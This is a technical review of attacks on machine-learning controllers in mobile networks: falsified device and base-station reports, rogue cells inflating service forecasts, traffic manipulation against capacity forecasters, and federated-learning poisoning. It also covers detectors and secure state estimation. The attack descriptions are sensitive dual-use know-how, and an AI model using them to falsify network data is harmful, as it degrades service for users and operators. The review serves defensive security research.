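The demonstration covers only the first part of the traffic-steering loop. The application that predicts service quality did not exist in that software version, so the demonstration couldn't test whether false data would mislead it. The data were simulated and fixed, so the model's output couldn't trigger a handover and lead to new measurements. The paper reports no success rate and doesn't measure harm to other users. It describes how false signals could contaminate later training but doesn't test this.

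The attacker had more access than a phone's owner normally would. Her two starting signals came from the model's training data. She could also query the model directly, whereas a phone sees only whether the network moves it to another cell. Several applications contribute to that decision, and each test would require the phone to change its behaviour and wait. The paper doesn't say whether the search changed the cell's own KPIs, which a phone can't set directly.

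### The 77.74% figure

Ergu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) report a larger effect in *Unmasking Vulnerabilities*. They attacked a reinforcement learning model that assigns radio resources to 40 user devices served by four base stations. They had trained the model on data from 89 hours of experiments on Colosseum, a large wireless network emulator. According to the paper's summary, the attack reduced user data rates by up to 40% and packet delivery by up to 77.74%.

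The paper never says how many devices or jammers take part. It mentions "a group of compromised users or jammers" and fake devices that broadcast false signals, but the attack itself works on the model's input data. Its central step is

$$\mathbf{x}_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(\mathbf{x}_k + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} J),\; \mathbf{x}-\epsilon,\; \mathbf{x}+\epsilon\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the original channel data, $J$ is the attacker's objective, and the clipping keeps every value within $\epsilon = 0.01$ of the original. The attacker needs the model's gradients and can change every value in the channel data, not just the values that a few phones supply. The results therefore show how sensitive the model is to small changes in its input, not what three phones among 40 could do.

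Phones might also be unable to make changes this small. A phone reports its channel quality on a scale of 16 levels. If the model rescales these to run from 0 to 1, the smallest possible change is about 0.07, or seven times the attack's limit.

The headline figures need correcting too:

| Measure | No attack | One-step attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data rate for video users (Mbps) | 3.39 | 3.01 | 2.36 |
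| Data rate for low-latency users (Mbps) | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| "Packet delivery rate" | 82.58% | 82.01% | 22.26% |
| Successful resource allocations | 52,511 | 40,834 | 9,473 |

The 77.74% figure is 100% minus the rate under attack, 22.26%. But the rate was only 82.58% before the attack, so it fell by about 60 percentage points, or 73% of its original value. The paper defines this rate as the share of resource allocation attempts that succeed, so it doesn't directly measure packet delivery.

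The 40% loss applies only to the low-latency users, whose data rate fell from 0.05 to 0.03 megabits per second. Because the paper rounds these rates to two decimals, the true loss could be from about 22% to 55%. The figure for video users, about 30%, is more precise.

Ergu and colleagues also report results for networks of 10, 20, 30 and 40 users. These figures are the total number of users in each network, not the number of attackers. The loss was between 25% and 30% in all four networks.

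The one-step attack hardly changed the delivery rate, while the new one cut it to about a quarter. This gap is surprising because both attacks stay within the same limit. The paper attributes it to the new attack's direct influence on the model's decision policy, but doesn't explain why successful allocations fell by 82% while video users lost only 30% of their data rate.

### Device attacks in 2025 and 2026

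Newer studies still differ widely in what they allow the attacker to control. In *Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks*, Legashev, Zhigalov and Parfenov (2025) simulated a base station in central Boston and trained a linear model to predict how much a signal weakens on its way to each user. They then used the fast gradient sign method to alter between 20% and 99.999% of the records.

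The mean squared error rose by 33%, from 38.5 to 51.4, when the attack covered nearly all records. The team describes the effect as insignificant in every other setting it tried. If each altered record affects only its own prediction, false records from three users in 50 would raise the average error by about 2%. A detector recognised altered records with 98% accuracy, but it had learned from examples of the same attack.

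A single phone can do far more harm if its false report makes the network waste shared resources. *PRB Starvation at Slot Time via Rank Indicator Inflation*, described earlier, simulates this with four phones, one of which inflates its rank. The base station sends that phone too many data streams, the delivery fails, and no phone benefits from the resource blocks used. The phone also harms its own service, but the scheduler keeps selecting it.

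The reason is the scheduler's definition of fairness. It ranks each phone $i$ by

$$\text{priority}_i = \frac{\text{rate the phone could receive now}}{\text{average rate it has received so far}}$$

Suppose an attacker's phone and an honest phone have both averaged 5 megabits per second and can both receive 10, but the attacker claims hers can receive 20. Her phone's priority is 4 and the honest phone's is 2, so the scheduler serves hers. Assume each phone's new average is 90% of its old average plus 10% of what it has just received. If the deliveries to her phone succeeded, its average would rise and the scheduler would serve the honest phone after three steps.

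Because they fail, neither she nor the honest phone receives anything, and both averages shrink by 10% at each step. After ten steps, her priority is about 11.5 and the honest phone's is about 5.7, so hers is still twice as high. The honest phone never gets a turn as long as she keeps up the claim.

The paper recommends checking whether the information a phone reports is consistent before allocating resources, and keeping a record of the blocks each phone uses. The result applies to one conventional scheduling rule, with no learned model, and the paper makes no claim about an attack over the air. A learned scheduler could have the same weakness if it gives priority to phones that receive nothing, but this experiment can't show whether it would.

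The jammer in *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing*, whose surrogate model was described earlier, can also mislead the model that divides resources between slices while that model is learning. The model learns from how well the network keeps its service agreements. When the jammer blocks transmissions to other people's phones, those phones truthfully report that the data didn't arrive. This makes a good decision look bad, so the model learns to avoid it.

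Any jammer can interrupt a connection. A learning model delays recovery because it returns to good decisions only gradually after the jamming stops.

These attackers need very different abilities:

| Study | Who attacks | Knowledge of the model | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | 1 to 8 of 16 phones | Complete copy | Other phones |
| Legashev and colleagues | Almost all records | Gradients | Anyone whose record changes |
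| *PRB Starvation at Slot Time via Rank Indicator Inflation* | 1 of 4 phones | No learned model | Other phones and the attacker |
| *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* | A jammer outside the network | A surrogate | Users of the jammed slices |

Tests with real equipment have so far not shown what a few user devices can do to a learned model. Gajjar and colleagues used a real O-RAN testbed and emulated networks to attack an xApp that classifies interference and an rApp that saves power. But their attacker is the malicious application described earlier, so the false values don't have to pass through a phone, a radio channel and a base station first. Shaik and Borgaonkar used phones and radio signals, but didn't attack a specific learned model.

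### Groups of compromised devices

An attacker can assemble a group of devices by buying phones and subscriptions or by taking over other people's devices. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that someone who learns to bypass the protections of one phone can reuse the method on others of the same brand. Mayhoub and colleagues list botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices controlled by one attacker, among the threats to the metrics that O-RAN applications use.

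A large botnet can still have few members in any one place. Suppose an attacker has hijacked 1% of all phones, spread at random. In a cell with 50 connected phones, the chance that at least one is hijacked is about 39%, and the chance that three or more are is only 1.4%. The attacker would almost never control half of the phones in a cell, the share used in the strongest attack on a scheduler.

Attacks that need only one phone suit a botnet much better. If the same 1% of phones were hijacked, about 18% of groups of 20 phones would contain at least one, which is enough for the false-position attack. Across a country, that could mean small losses for many users. Bought phones are better suited to attacks that need several phones in the same cell, because their owner can put them all there.

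More devices don't always do proportionally more harm. Three of the six computers in the slicing experiment were nearly useless to the attacker, and the second false position raised the average in some cells.

The scheduler attack by Le and colleagues grew stronger with more phones, but it relied on a copy of the model. If a botnet's owner has no copy and can only guess, some of the botnet's devices may cancel out the effects of others.

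## What can false reports from base stations do?

A base station compiles the reports of every device it serves and adds figures that no phone supplies. Whoever controls the station can therefore send the controller false data about a whole cell, while a phone's owner can falsify the reports of only one device.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a paper on learned control in radio networks, divides measurement channels into two groups. One contains load estimates that depend on phones' reports. The other contains values that the base station computes itself, such as the share of resource blocks in use. A phone can influence these values by sending real traffic, but it can't forge them. An operator who distrusts some phones can compare their reports with the base station's own figures. This doesn't help if the attacker controls the base station and can alter both. The paper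 treats a compromised base station as a separate kind of attacker.

The company that runs a base station may also have a financial motive to send false reports. When an operator lacks capacity, its customers can use another company's cell, and the operator pays that company for the service. Aizikovich and colleagues point out that the company can then earn more if its cell attracts devices that other cells would serve better. Such an attacker already owns the equipment, so it doesn't have to break in. In a network with only one operator, an attacker might gain the same control over a cell by tampering with its hardware or software before delivery.

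### A cell that claims to offer better service

*Rogue Cell* presents APATE, an attack on the service predictor in the traffic-steering loop. The loop moves poorly served phones to the neighbouring cell with the best forecast, so a hostile cell gains phones if the predictor's forecast for it is too high.

The attacker can change only its own cell's KPIs, but it knows which steering method the network uses. It trains a substitute for the predictor and uses HopSkipJump, described earlier, to search for false KPIs that mislead the substitute. HopSkipJump needs only a model's outputs, but those must be categories, so Aizikovich and colleagues sorted the forecasts into poor, average, good and excellent. When the attacker finds KPIs that lift its cell into a higher category, it sends them to the controller.

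They write the attacker's problem as

$$\boldsymbol{\delta}^* = \arg\max_{\boldsymbol{\delta}} \; L\big(Q(R+\boldsymbol{\delta}),\, y\big)$$

Here $R$ is the cell's true KPIs, $Q$ is the predictor, $y$ is the correct forecast and $L$ measures the error. As written, the formula also rewards a forecast that is far too low, which would drive phones away. It doesn't limit the change $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, and the paper doesn't report how far the false KPIs were from the true ones.

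The experiment connected a simulated network of six cells and 50 randomly moving devices to the O-RAN Software Community's controller software. After each step, the simulator sent new KPIs to the controller and carried out the handovers the controller requested. A false report could therefore change later measurements, which was impossible with the fixed data Habler and colleagues used.

In one scenario only cell 5 was hostile, and in the other cells 1 and 5 both were. The team compared each attack with a normal run in which the devices had the same starting positions and speeds. The table gives the average number of devices each cell served.

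| Cell | Normal run | Cell 5 hostile | Second normal run | Cells 1 and 5 hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.14 | 8.81 | 8.97 | 13.83 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 4.21 | 4.27 | 3.73 |
| 3 | 14.01 | 14.31 | 6.82 | 5.55 |
| 4 | 4.59 | 3.83 | 11.04 | 8.45 |
| 5 | 4.27 | 10.61 | 4.56 | 11.21 |
| 6 | 14.34 | 8.21 | 14.34 | 7.23 |

The hostile cell served about two and a half times as many devices as in the normal run (a ratio of 10.61 to 4.27), which is an increase of 148.5%. The paper's summary reports a "248.5% greater" allocation, but 248.5% is the ratio expressed as a percentage.

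The ratio is also large because cell 5 normally served few devices. It gained 6.34 on average, which would be an increase of only about 45% for a cell that normally serves 14. Cell 6 lost nearly as many (6.13), and the other four cells changed little. When two cells were hostile, together they served half of all devices, up from 27%.

Each average appears to come from the successive steps of a single run, so the results don't show how much the gain depends on where the devices start. Users who moved to an overrated cell plausibly got worse service, but the team counted devices without measuring their service or the payments between operators.

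The team also did not compare APATE with a cell that simply exaggerates its reports. In the invented forecast at the start of this report, each extra megabit per second of claimed throughput raised the forecast by 0.9. A cell could exploit that without training a substitute model or running a search. Le and colleagues used random noise to separate the effect of knowing the model from the effect of sending false data. A similar test here would show whether the substitute model makes the attack more effective.

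### Comparing a cell with its past and with the network

Aizikovich and colleagues also built a detector, MARRS, which can run as an xApp on the controller. It uses autoencoders, neural networks trained to compress their input into a short code and reconstruct the input from that code. An autoencoder trained on normal data usually reconstructs normal data well and unfamiliar data badly. The autoencoders in MARRS use long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of recurrent neural network designed to retain information over long sequences.

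MARRS starts from 11 features per cell. They include the cell's throughput, how many devices it serves, how many have just joined or left, and the mean and spread of its devices' signal strength. One autoencoder per cell compresses a short history of these features into a code $\mathbf{h}_i$. The detector then joins this code to the average code of the other cells:

$$\mathbf{u}_i = \Big(\mathbf{h}_i,\; \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\mathbf{h}_j\Big)$$

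A second autoencoder uses $\mathbf{u}_i$ to reconstruct the cell's original features. If the reconstruction error reaches a threshold, MARRS marks the report as untrusted. Including the other cells helps because unusual values aren't always suspicious. A sudden rise in the number of devices in one cell is more plausible if the neighbouring cells are losing devices at the same time.

The team trained the autoencoders on 10,531 records from normal runs. In the test, MARRS caught every hostile record, with an accuracy of 99.2%, a precision of 95.8% (the share of its alarms that were correct) and an F1 score of 0.978. The F1 score was 0.69 for an isolation forest and 0.73 for a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal data.

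Together, these figures imply that about 18% of the test records were hostile and that MARRS raised a false alarm on about 1% of the normal ones. Attacks would probably be much rarer in a real network. If one record in 1,000 were hostile, about ten alarms in eleven would be false. Judging several time windows together, for instance by majority vote, removed all the false alarms in the test, but MARRS no longer caught every attack.

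It is less clear how much the comparison with other cells contributes. An autoencoder that used only the cell's own data scored 0.964, and adding the other cells' average features raised this to 0.965. Only the full two-stage design reached 0.978. The figures for the own-data version also contain an error. The paper reports a precision of 93.2%, no missed attacks and an accuracy of 91.7%, but accuracy can't be lower than precision when no attacks are missed.

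The attacker did not adapt to MARRS. It chose its false KPIs to mislead the service predictor and took no account of the detector. An attacker who knew about MARRS would try to solve

$$\max_{\boldsymbol{\delta}} \; Q(R+\boldsymbol{\delta}) \quad \text{such that} \quad \ell\big(F(R+\boldsymbol{\delta}),\, R+\boldsymbol{\delta}\big) < \tau$$

where $F$ is the detector's reconstruction, $\ell$ is the reconstruction error and $\tau$ is the threshold. The hostile cell has every report it ever sent, so it could train its own copy of the autoencoder for its cell. It would have to guess the other cells' average code. The added condition might force it to make smaller changes and settle for fewer extra devices, but nobody has measured how many it would still gain.

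Choosing the threshold also required some knowledge of the attack, because the team set it to maximise the F1 score, which can't be calculated without examples of hostile records. The paper doesn't say whether these examples were separate from the test data. The training data must be free of false reports. If a cell exaggerates from its first day in the network, MARRS would learn the exaggeration as normal behaviour.

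### False records about individual devices

The *KPI Poisoning* study concerns records about individual devices rather than whole cells. Alimohammadi and colleagues assume that the controller is trustworthy, so the attacker must falsify the values before they reach the controller.

Their records contain six KPIs: throughput, resource blocks used and packets per second, each for both directions. To create false values for each chosen device, the team multiplied the mean and covariance of the device's KPI distribution by a factor between 1.2 and 1.5, then drew values at random from the resulting distribution. At a factor of 1.2, a device with an average throughput of 10 megabits per second would appear to average 12.

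Small changes were the hardest to detect, but Alimohammadi and colleagues also expect them to do less harm, so an attacker who wants to do more damage has to accept a higher risk of detection.

In their December 2025 follow-up, *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN*, Alimohammadi and colleagues ran the detector as an xApp that checked live reports. It examined ten records at a time:

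| Inflation factor | False records detected | Normal records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 98.29% | 0.01% |
| 1.3 | 97.99% | 0.01% |
| 1.4 | 99.40% | 0.02% |
| 1.5 | 99.00% | 0.01% |

Larger changes were no longer clearly easier to detect. This may be partly because the follow-up used only series of ten records and left out the shorter ones that had caused the most mistakes before. Three other types of neural network performed about as well as the LSTM.

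If 50 devices each send one record per second, even a false-alarm rate of 0.01% produces about 18 false alarms an hour. The rate could be higher in a real network, because the test network had no fading or interference, which make KPIs fluctuate without any falsification.

The detector stores records that pass the check in a database that other xApps read. Checking one second's records took about 7 milliseconds for 50 devices and 74 milliseconds for 500. An operator can let very time-sensitive xApps read the reports directly, but the detector then does not protect those xApps.

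Unlike MARRS, this detector was trained on labelled examples of the same attack it was tested on. Those examples may also have been unusually easy to recognise, because real throughput tends to rise and fall gradually, whereas random draws can jump from one second to the next. An attacker who multiplied each true value by 1.2 would preserve the original pattern of rises and falls, and neither study tested this. Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may miss slow, stealthy changes if its training data don't cover the full range of normal conditions.

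### What makes a live forecast hard to attack

Operators also forecast each cell's traffic to assign capacity in advance. A forecasting model typically receives the last $T$ measurements, $(x_{t-T+1}, \dots, x_t)$, and predicts the next one. At the next step, the oldest measurement drops out and a new one is added.

Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil (2026), in *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters*, identify three constraints on an attacker who works while such a model is running:

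- **Input windows overlap.** One measurement enters $T$ successive forecasts, so a change that harms the next forecast may improve a later one.
- **The past is fixed.** The attacker can influence the current measurement but can't change those the model has already received.
- **The future is unknown.** The attacker wants the forecast to be wrong, but nobody yet knows what the right answer will be.

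Standard gradient attacks ignore these constraints. They change every value in a window and treat each window separately. Such an attack might raise the 9:50 value by 5 in the window that ends at 10:00 and lower the same value by 5 in the next window. The network recorded only one value at 9:50, so no attacker could make both changes.

*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), which concerns forecasting in general, requires the change at each moment in time to be the same in every window that includes it. Its method adds up the gradients from all those windows to compute the change. A live attacker would still have to choose each change before the later measurements arrive.

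### Adding and withdrawing real traffic

In the study by Miermont and colleagues, the base station has not been compromised, and the attacker is an outsider with some mobile devices. The attacker listens to the station's unencrypted control channel, which carries its resource assignments, and uses them to work out the cell's total traffic. She then changes that traffic by making her devices send more data or by disconnecting devices that normally transmit all the time.

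The targeted model forecasts how much capacity the operator should provide. Too little capacity breaks service agreements, while too much only wastes resources, so the model's training penalises shortfalls more heavily. If $z$ is the forecast minus the actual demand, with traffic rescaled so that the peak in the training data is 1, the cost in this study is

$$\text{cost}(z) = \begin{cases} 1 - 0.1z & \text{if } z \le 0 \\ 1 - 10z & \text{if } 0 < z \le 0.1 \\ z - 0.1 & \text{if } z > 0.1 \end{cases}$$

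If demand is 0.40, the penalty is zero for a forecast of 0.50, 0.2 for a forecast of 0.70, and just over 1 for a forecast of 0.39. Pushing the forecast slightly below demand therefore does far more harm than pushing it well above.

At each step, the attacker estimates the coming demand. She then uses the model, or a surrogate, to find what the forecast would be if she left the traffic alone, added a fixed amount or withdrew the same amount. She chooses the option with the highest estimated cost. If the model would forecast 0.45 for a demand of 0.40, withdrawing traffic might push the forecast below 0.40. If it would forecast 0.70, she probably can't cause a shortfall, so she adds traffic to increase the waste.

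The team tested this on two sets of real traffic records, with a separate model for each location. One set covers 25 squares at the center of a map of Milan, in ten-minute intervals from late 2013. The International Telecommunication Union released the other in 2024, and it gives hourly figures for 30 base stations. The attacker could change the current measurement by 10% of peak traffic, and the table shows the results when her estimates of future demand were fairly good.

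| Dataset | Average cost before | Average cost under attack | Forecasts below demand before | Forecasts below demand under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan | 0.13 | 0.31 | 2.9% | 10.5% |
| International Telecommunication Union | 0.13 | 0.23 | 2.3% | 4.4% |

The models' forecasts shifted by similar amounts in both datasets. The harm was greater in Milan because more of the forecasts there were only just above demand, so a small decrease was enough to cause a shortfall. An operator could reduce this vulnerability by leaving a larger margin, but more capacity would then go unused every day.

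Better estimates of future demand helped the attacker, but being able to change more traffic helped more. The attacker's chosen changes did more harm than random changes of the same size. The effect was strongest on the next forecast, still noticeable on the one after, and then faded as the altered values left the six-value window.

The order of the attacks by harm reversed when the team trained new models on attacked data and tested them on clean data. With changes of 10% of the peak, random additions and withdrawals raised the average cost by 0.10, while changes based on fairly good estimates raised it by 0.06 and changes based on perfect foresight by only 0.01. Miermont and colleagues suggest that well-chosen changes follow a pattern that a model can learn without losing accuracy on normal traffic. An attacker who wants to damage future versions of the model might therefore do more harm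 with random changes.

The team simulated the attacker's estimates of future demand by adding random errors to the true future values. A real attacker would need her own working forecast. Withdrawing traffic is also harder than in the experiment, where the team subtracted it from recordings that contained none of the attacker's traffic. A real attacker would first have to keep devices running whose traffic adds up to as much as 10% of the cell's peak, and the model would learn from that traffic too.

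An attacker who controlled a base station would have a much easier task, because they could read the station's load without eavesdropping and report a lower figure without disconnecting anyone. They would still face the three time constraints. Miermont and colleagues didn't test this attack, but because the traffic figure is their model's only input, the same false figure would produce the same forecast however it arose.

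### A stress test from 2023

In *Breaking Boundaries*, Ilbert, Hoang and colleagues (2023) assume a far more powerful attacker, who knows the forecasting model and its training data completely and can change any past value at any of 100 base stations. They call this "poisoning", although the attack in their tests alters the input of a trained model. They describe it as a stress test and concede that altering data from all 100 stations at every step is implausible in practice.

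The model predicted hourly call volumes in Milan from the volumes one, two and 24 hours earlier. The attacker used projected gradient descent to change these inputs by up to 40% of the traffic's range. The results don't show what a live attacker could achieve, because this attacker could alter past call volumes and knew the true future volumes.

The study is still useful for what it found about the price of defences when nobody attacks:

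| Forecasting system | Mean squared error on clean data |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.0173 |
| Model trained on attacked data | 0.0509 |
| Classifier and noise remover before the ordinary model | 0.0190 |

On clean data, adversarial training almost tripled the error, while the combined system was only about 10% worse than the ordinary model. The combined system's classifier wrongly flagged 39% of clean inputs as attacked, which Ilbert and colleagues attribute to the large natural swings in traffic, but the noise remover evidently did little damage to those inputs. On attacked data, the combined system usually also did better than the adversarially trained model, except when the attacker had altered every input.

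Miermont and colleagues are more hopeful about adversarial training, because their models lost little accuracy after training on well-chosen changes to the inputs. But they used smaller changes and a different measure of error, so we can't tell from the two studies how much accuracy an operator would lose by using this defence.

### Fake stations that help train a shared model

In federated learning, base stations train a forecasting model together without sharing their traffic records. A server sends the current model to every station. Each station adjusts the model to its own data and returns the adjusted parameters, and the server combines them, usually by averaging:

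$$\boldsymbol{\theta}^{t+1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\boldsymbol{\theta}_i^t$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\theta}_i^t$ is the list of parameters that station $i$ returns in round $t$.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction*, studied fake base stations that join this process. The attacker sees the shared model but not the honest stations' data or the server's rule for combining results. It picks a bad model $\hat{\boldsymbol{\theta}}$ that it wants the shared one to resemble, and each fake station returns

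$$\boldsymbol{\theta}_i^t = \eta\,\hat{\boldsymbol{\theta}} + (1-\eta)\,\boldsymbol{\theta}^t$$

The number $\eta$ sets how far the fake station overshoots its target. Suppose the model has a single parameter, currently 2, and the attacker wants it to be 0. Nine honest stations return 2.1. With $\eta = 10$, one fake station returns $10 \times 0 - 9 \times 2 = -18$. The shared model's new parameter is the average of the ten values, $(18.9 - 18)/10 = 0.09$, which is close to the attacker's target.

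Zhang and colleagues propose a defence that looks for values that stand out, such as −18 among values of 2.1. For each parameter, the server estimates a normal range from all the returned values, discards those outside it and takes a weighted average of the rest. They report that both their attack and their defence outperformed earlier ones on traffic data from Milan.

In this attack, the fake station supplies false parameters instead of false measurements, which changes the model that every participating station uses. Honest stations can still receive bad forecasts even if they measure their traffic perfectly, and the problem lasts after the fake station has gone, until further training repairs the model. A false traffic measurement, by contrast, directly affects only the forecasts whose windows contain it, mostly for one cell. MARRS and the KPI detectors wouldn't detect false parameters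 because they examine measurements.

Zhang and colleagues chose fake stations because they consider real ones very hard to take over, and they argue that an attacker could build imitations cheaply with open-source software. But the server would also have to accept an imitation as a participant, and the paper doesn't explain how the imitation would pass the server's identity checks. The hostile operator in *Rogue Cell* wouldn't need to take over a station or get past identity checks, because it already runs a real station that the network has admitted. It could also send false parameters if the companies that share a network decided to train a model together.

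## How many false reports can a network withstand?

If several devices measure the same quantity, a few false reports need not change the result much. Suppose seven sensors measure the strength of one signal. Four are honest and, because of ordinary noise, report 9, 10, 11 and 12 dB. An attacker controls the other three. If all three report 100 dB, the mean rises to about 49 dB, but the median, the fourth value in order of size, is only 12 dB. If all three report 0 dB, the median is 9 dB. The attacker can't move the median outside the range of the honest reports. If she controlled four of the seven sensors, she could set it to any value.

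Suppose six reports arrive, three of 10 and three of 20, and up to three may be false. The true value could be 10, with three false reports of 20, or it could be 20, with three false reports of 10. The fusion centre receives the same six numbers in both cases, so no rule for combining them can be right in both. A network can guarantee the correction of false reports of a single quantity only if fewer than half of the reports are false.

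Detecting that some reports are false requires fewer honest sensors than correcting them. Without noise, any disagreement proves that at least one report is false, even if only one of the six sensors is honest. The fusion centre could also keep both answers, which is good enough if the network would act the same way whether the true value is 10 or 20. *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (2023) describes a method that returns a set of possible values instead of a single one, and so doesn't need an honest majority.

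The trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. With seven reports, the fusion centre could drop the two highest and the two lowest and average the other three. The result stays within the range of the honest reports if at most two reports are false, and it is usually less noisy than the median.

Robust averages like these protect only the summary. To transmit to one phone, a base station needs an estimate of that phone's channel, which the other phones don't measure.

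### When the measurements differ

Control engineers call the general problem secure state estimation. The state is a list of numbers that describes a system at one moment and determines how it develops. A system is observable if its measurements over some period are enough to work out the state.

Suppose 30 phones are in cell A and 20 are in cell B. Each minute, a tenth of the phones in A move to B, and new arrivals replace them. No phones leave B. A counter in B reads 20 and then 23. Because the increase of 3 is a tenth of A's total, A must contain 30 phones. The whole system is therefore observable from a counter in B, but not from one in A, because the number of phones in A doesn't depend on the number in B.

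If $\mathbf{s}_t$ is the state at time $t$, the measurements that arrive are

$$\mathbf{s}_{t+1} = A\,\mathbf{s}_t, \qquad \mathbf{x}'_t = C\,\mathbf{s}_t + \boldsymbol{\delta}_t$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the state changes and $C$ describes what each channel measures. The attacker's change $\boldsymbol{\delta}_t$ can be of any size, but it is zero except in at most $q$ channels, and those channels stay the same throughout. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved that without noise the network can always recover the state exactly when

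$$N(\mathbf{d}) > 2q \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{d} \neq \mathbf{0}$$

Here $\mathbf{d}$ is the difference between two possible states, and $N(\mathbf{d})$ is the number of channels in which that difference would show up at some point during the period. In other words, the system must remain observable after losing any $2q$ channels.

The factor of two arises because the attacker can make the wrong state look as plausible as the true one. Suppose two states differ in only four channels, and she controls two of these. She makes her two report what they would show in the wrong state. Two channels then support each state and all the others fit both, so either pair could be the false one. If the states differed in five channels, three honest ones would contradict the wrong state, which would rule it out because at most two channels can be false.

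With seven measurements of one quantity, the network can withstand three false reports, because removing twice that many still leaves one measurement. With six measurements, it can withstand only two. *Secure State Estimation* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) compares this with error-correcting codes, which keep valid messages far enough apart that a damaged one is still closest to the original. The paper also points out that the same counting argument works for nonlinear systems, as long as there is no noise.

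### Why a hundred cells don't give a hundredfold redundancy

The number of measurements is a poor guide to how many false ones a network can withstand. In the example with two cells, a network with five counters in B could withstand two false ones, because any single counter would be enough to determine the whole state. With three counters in B and two in A, the network can withstand only one. An attacker who controls two of the three counters in B can misstate the number of phones there, and the counters in A provide no evidence that the count is false.

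Fawzi and colleagues also proved that almost all systems can withstand false reports on just under half of their channels, which is the highest limit possible. "Almost all" is used here in a mathematical sense, for systems whose matrices contain arbitrary numbers. But in a mobile network, many of these numbers are exactly zero, because a counter in one cell usually measures nothing about a cell on the other side of the city.

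If a hundred cells each report only their own load, and the loads vary independently, the network can't correct even one false report. If the operator adds two more independent measurements of each cell's load, for a total of 300, the network can correct one false report per cell, or a hundred altogether. But two false reports about the same cell are enough to defeat it, so it can withstand only one false report if they can occur anywhere.

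Even this assumes that the attacker has to take over each channel separately. If all three measurements of a cell pass through one base station, an attacker who takes over that station controls all three.

Comparing a cell with its neighbours, as the MARRS detector does, provides only statistical evidence, because a cell's actual load can change on its own, for instance when a concert ends.

### Noise and imperfect models

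If one of three sensors is compromised, a simple majority vote works only without noise, because uncompromised sensors rarely give exactly the same reading when there is noise. Mishra and colleagues instead test each pair of sensors, checking over a long period whether both sensors' readings fit the estimate calculated from them. Random errors average out over time, so a false report that does serious harm eventually stands out.

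They also proved that no method can guarantee a more accurate estimate than the best one possible from the least informative group of honest sensors the attacker might leave, because the attacker can make all the compromised sensors report zero.

For noise that stays within known limits, Pajic, Tabuada and colleagues (2015), in *Attack-Resilient State Estimation in the Presence of Noise*, derived a bound on the error:

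$$\text{error} \le 2 \cdot \max_{R}\big(\|O_R^{\dagger}\| \cdot \max\|\mathbf{w}_R\|\big)$$

$R$ is any group of channels left after removing twice the maximum number of false channels that the system can withstand. $\mathbf{w}_R$ is the noise in that group, and $\|O_R^{\dagger}\|$ measures how strongly calculating the state amplifies it. If the noise doubles, the bound doubles. An attacker who controls no more channels than the system can withstand therefore can't use the noise to cause an unlimited error.

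A system that passes the test for observability can still amplify errors greatly. Suppose each of the five counters in cell B may be wrong by one phone. The calculation for cell A multiplies the difference between two readings by ten, so even an uncompromised counter can make A's total wrong by 20. If two of the five counters are compromised, the error bound for the whole state is about 40 phones, which is more than the 30 phones actually in A.

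Errors in the model have a similar effect. If 12% of A's phones move each minute instead of the assumed 10%, B gains 3.6 phones on average and the network calculates that A has 36. An attacker can hide small changes among discrepancies of this size. *Robustness of Attack-Resilient State Estimators* (2014) also treats delays and badly synchronised clocks as model errors, and derives a limit on the resulting error in the estimate.

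Some applications only need an estimate whose error stays bounded, not the exact state. According to *Attack-Resilient H2, H-infinity, and L1 State Estimator* (2018), a weaker condition is enough for them: if any $2q$ channels are removed, every part of the state that the remaining channels can't reveal must fade on its own. Those channels could miss a brief burst of traffic, but they would have to reveal a lasting shift of customers to another cell.

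### Redundancy in a working network

Wired networks offer more ways to check one report against another. In a wide-area network, which connects data centres over long distances, the routers at both ends of each link count the bytes that cross it. In *CrossCheck*, Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues (2026) found that the two counts differed by less than 4% on 95% of links in a large cloud provider's network. Wrong inputs to that network's central controller had caused more than a third of its major outages over five years.

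CrossCheck also uses the fact that the traffic entering a router should equal the traffic leaving it. If a router receives 200 units and sends 120 over its other links, the last link must carry 80. In total, the system gets five estimates for each link. It groups those that lie within 5% of one another and chooses the group with the most support.

CrossCheck ran live for four weeks, without control over the network, and raised no false alarms. It detected the only known fault, a software error that had doubled the recorded traffic demand. In simulations, it raised no false alarms even when up to 30% of the counters wrongly read zero.

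These tests involved software and equipment faults, whereas an attacker could choose false values that agree with one another. CrossCheck provably corrects any false counts confined to a single link, even at both ends, if there is only normal noise elsewhere. This guarantee does not cover an attacker who controls several routers.

The core of a mobile network could count the traffic it sends to a base station and compare the total with the figure the station reports. It has no second measurement against which to check the signal strength a phone reports.

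### What trusted measurements add

A trusted measurement can replace many ordinary ones. Mitra, Ghawash and colleagues (2020), in *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust*, studied sensors that each observe part of a system and learn the rest from their neighbours. If up to three neighbours of any sensor may be hostile, their method needs one of the following for each piece of information a sensor can't obtain itself:

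- seven suitable neighbours
- one neighbour that the attacker can't compromise
- three neighbours of different types, if the attacker can break into only one type

The third option works even if the attacker takes over every device of that type. It could help against an attacker who has found a weakness in one brand of phone, as long as the network knows each phone's true brand.

A few well-placed trusted sensors can thus make a sparse network as resilient as a dense one. However, Mitra and colleagues proved that choosing the best places for them is an NP-complete problem, so no known method solves all large cases quickly.

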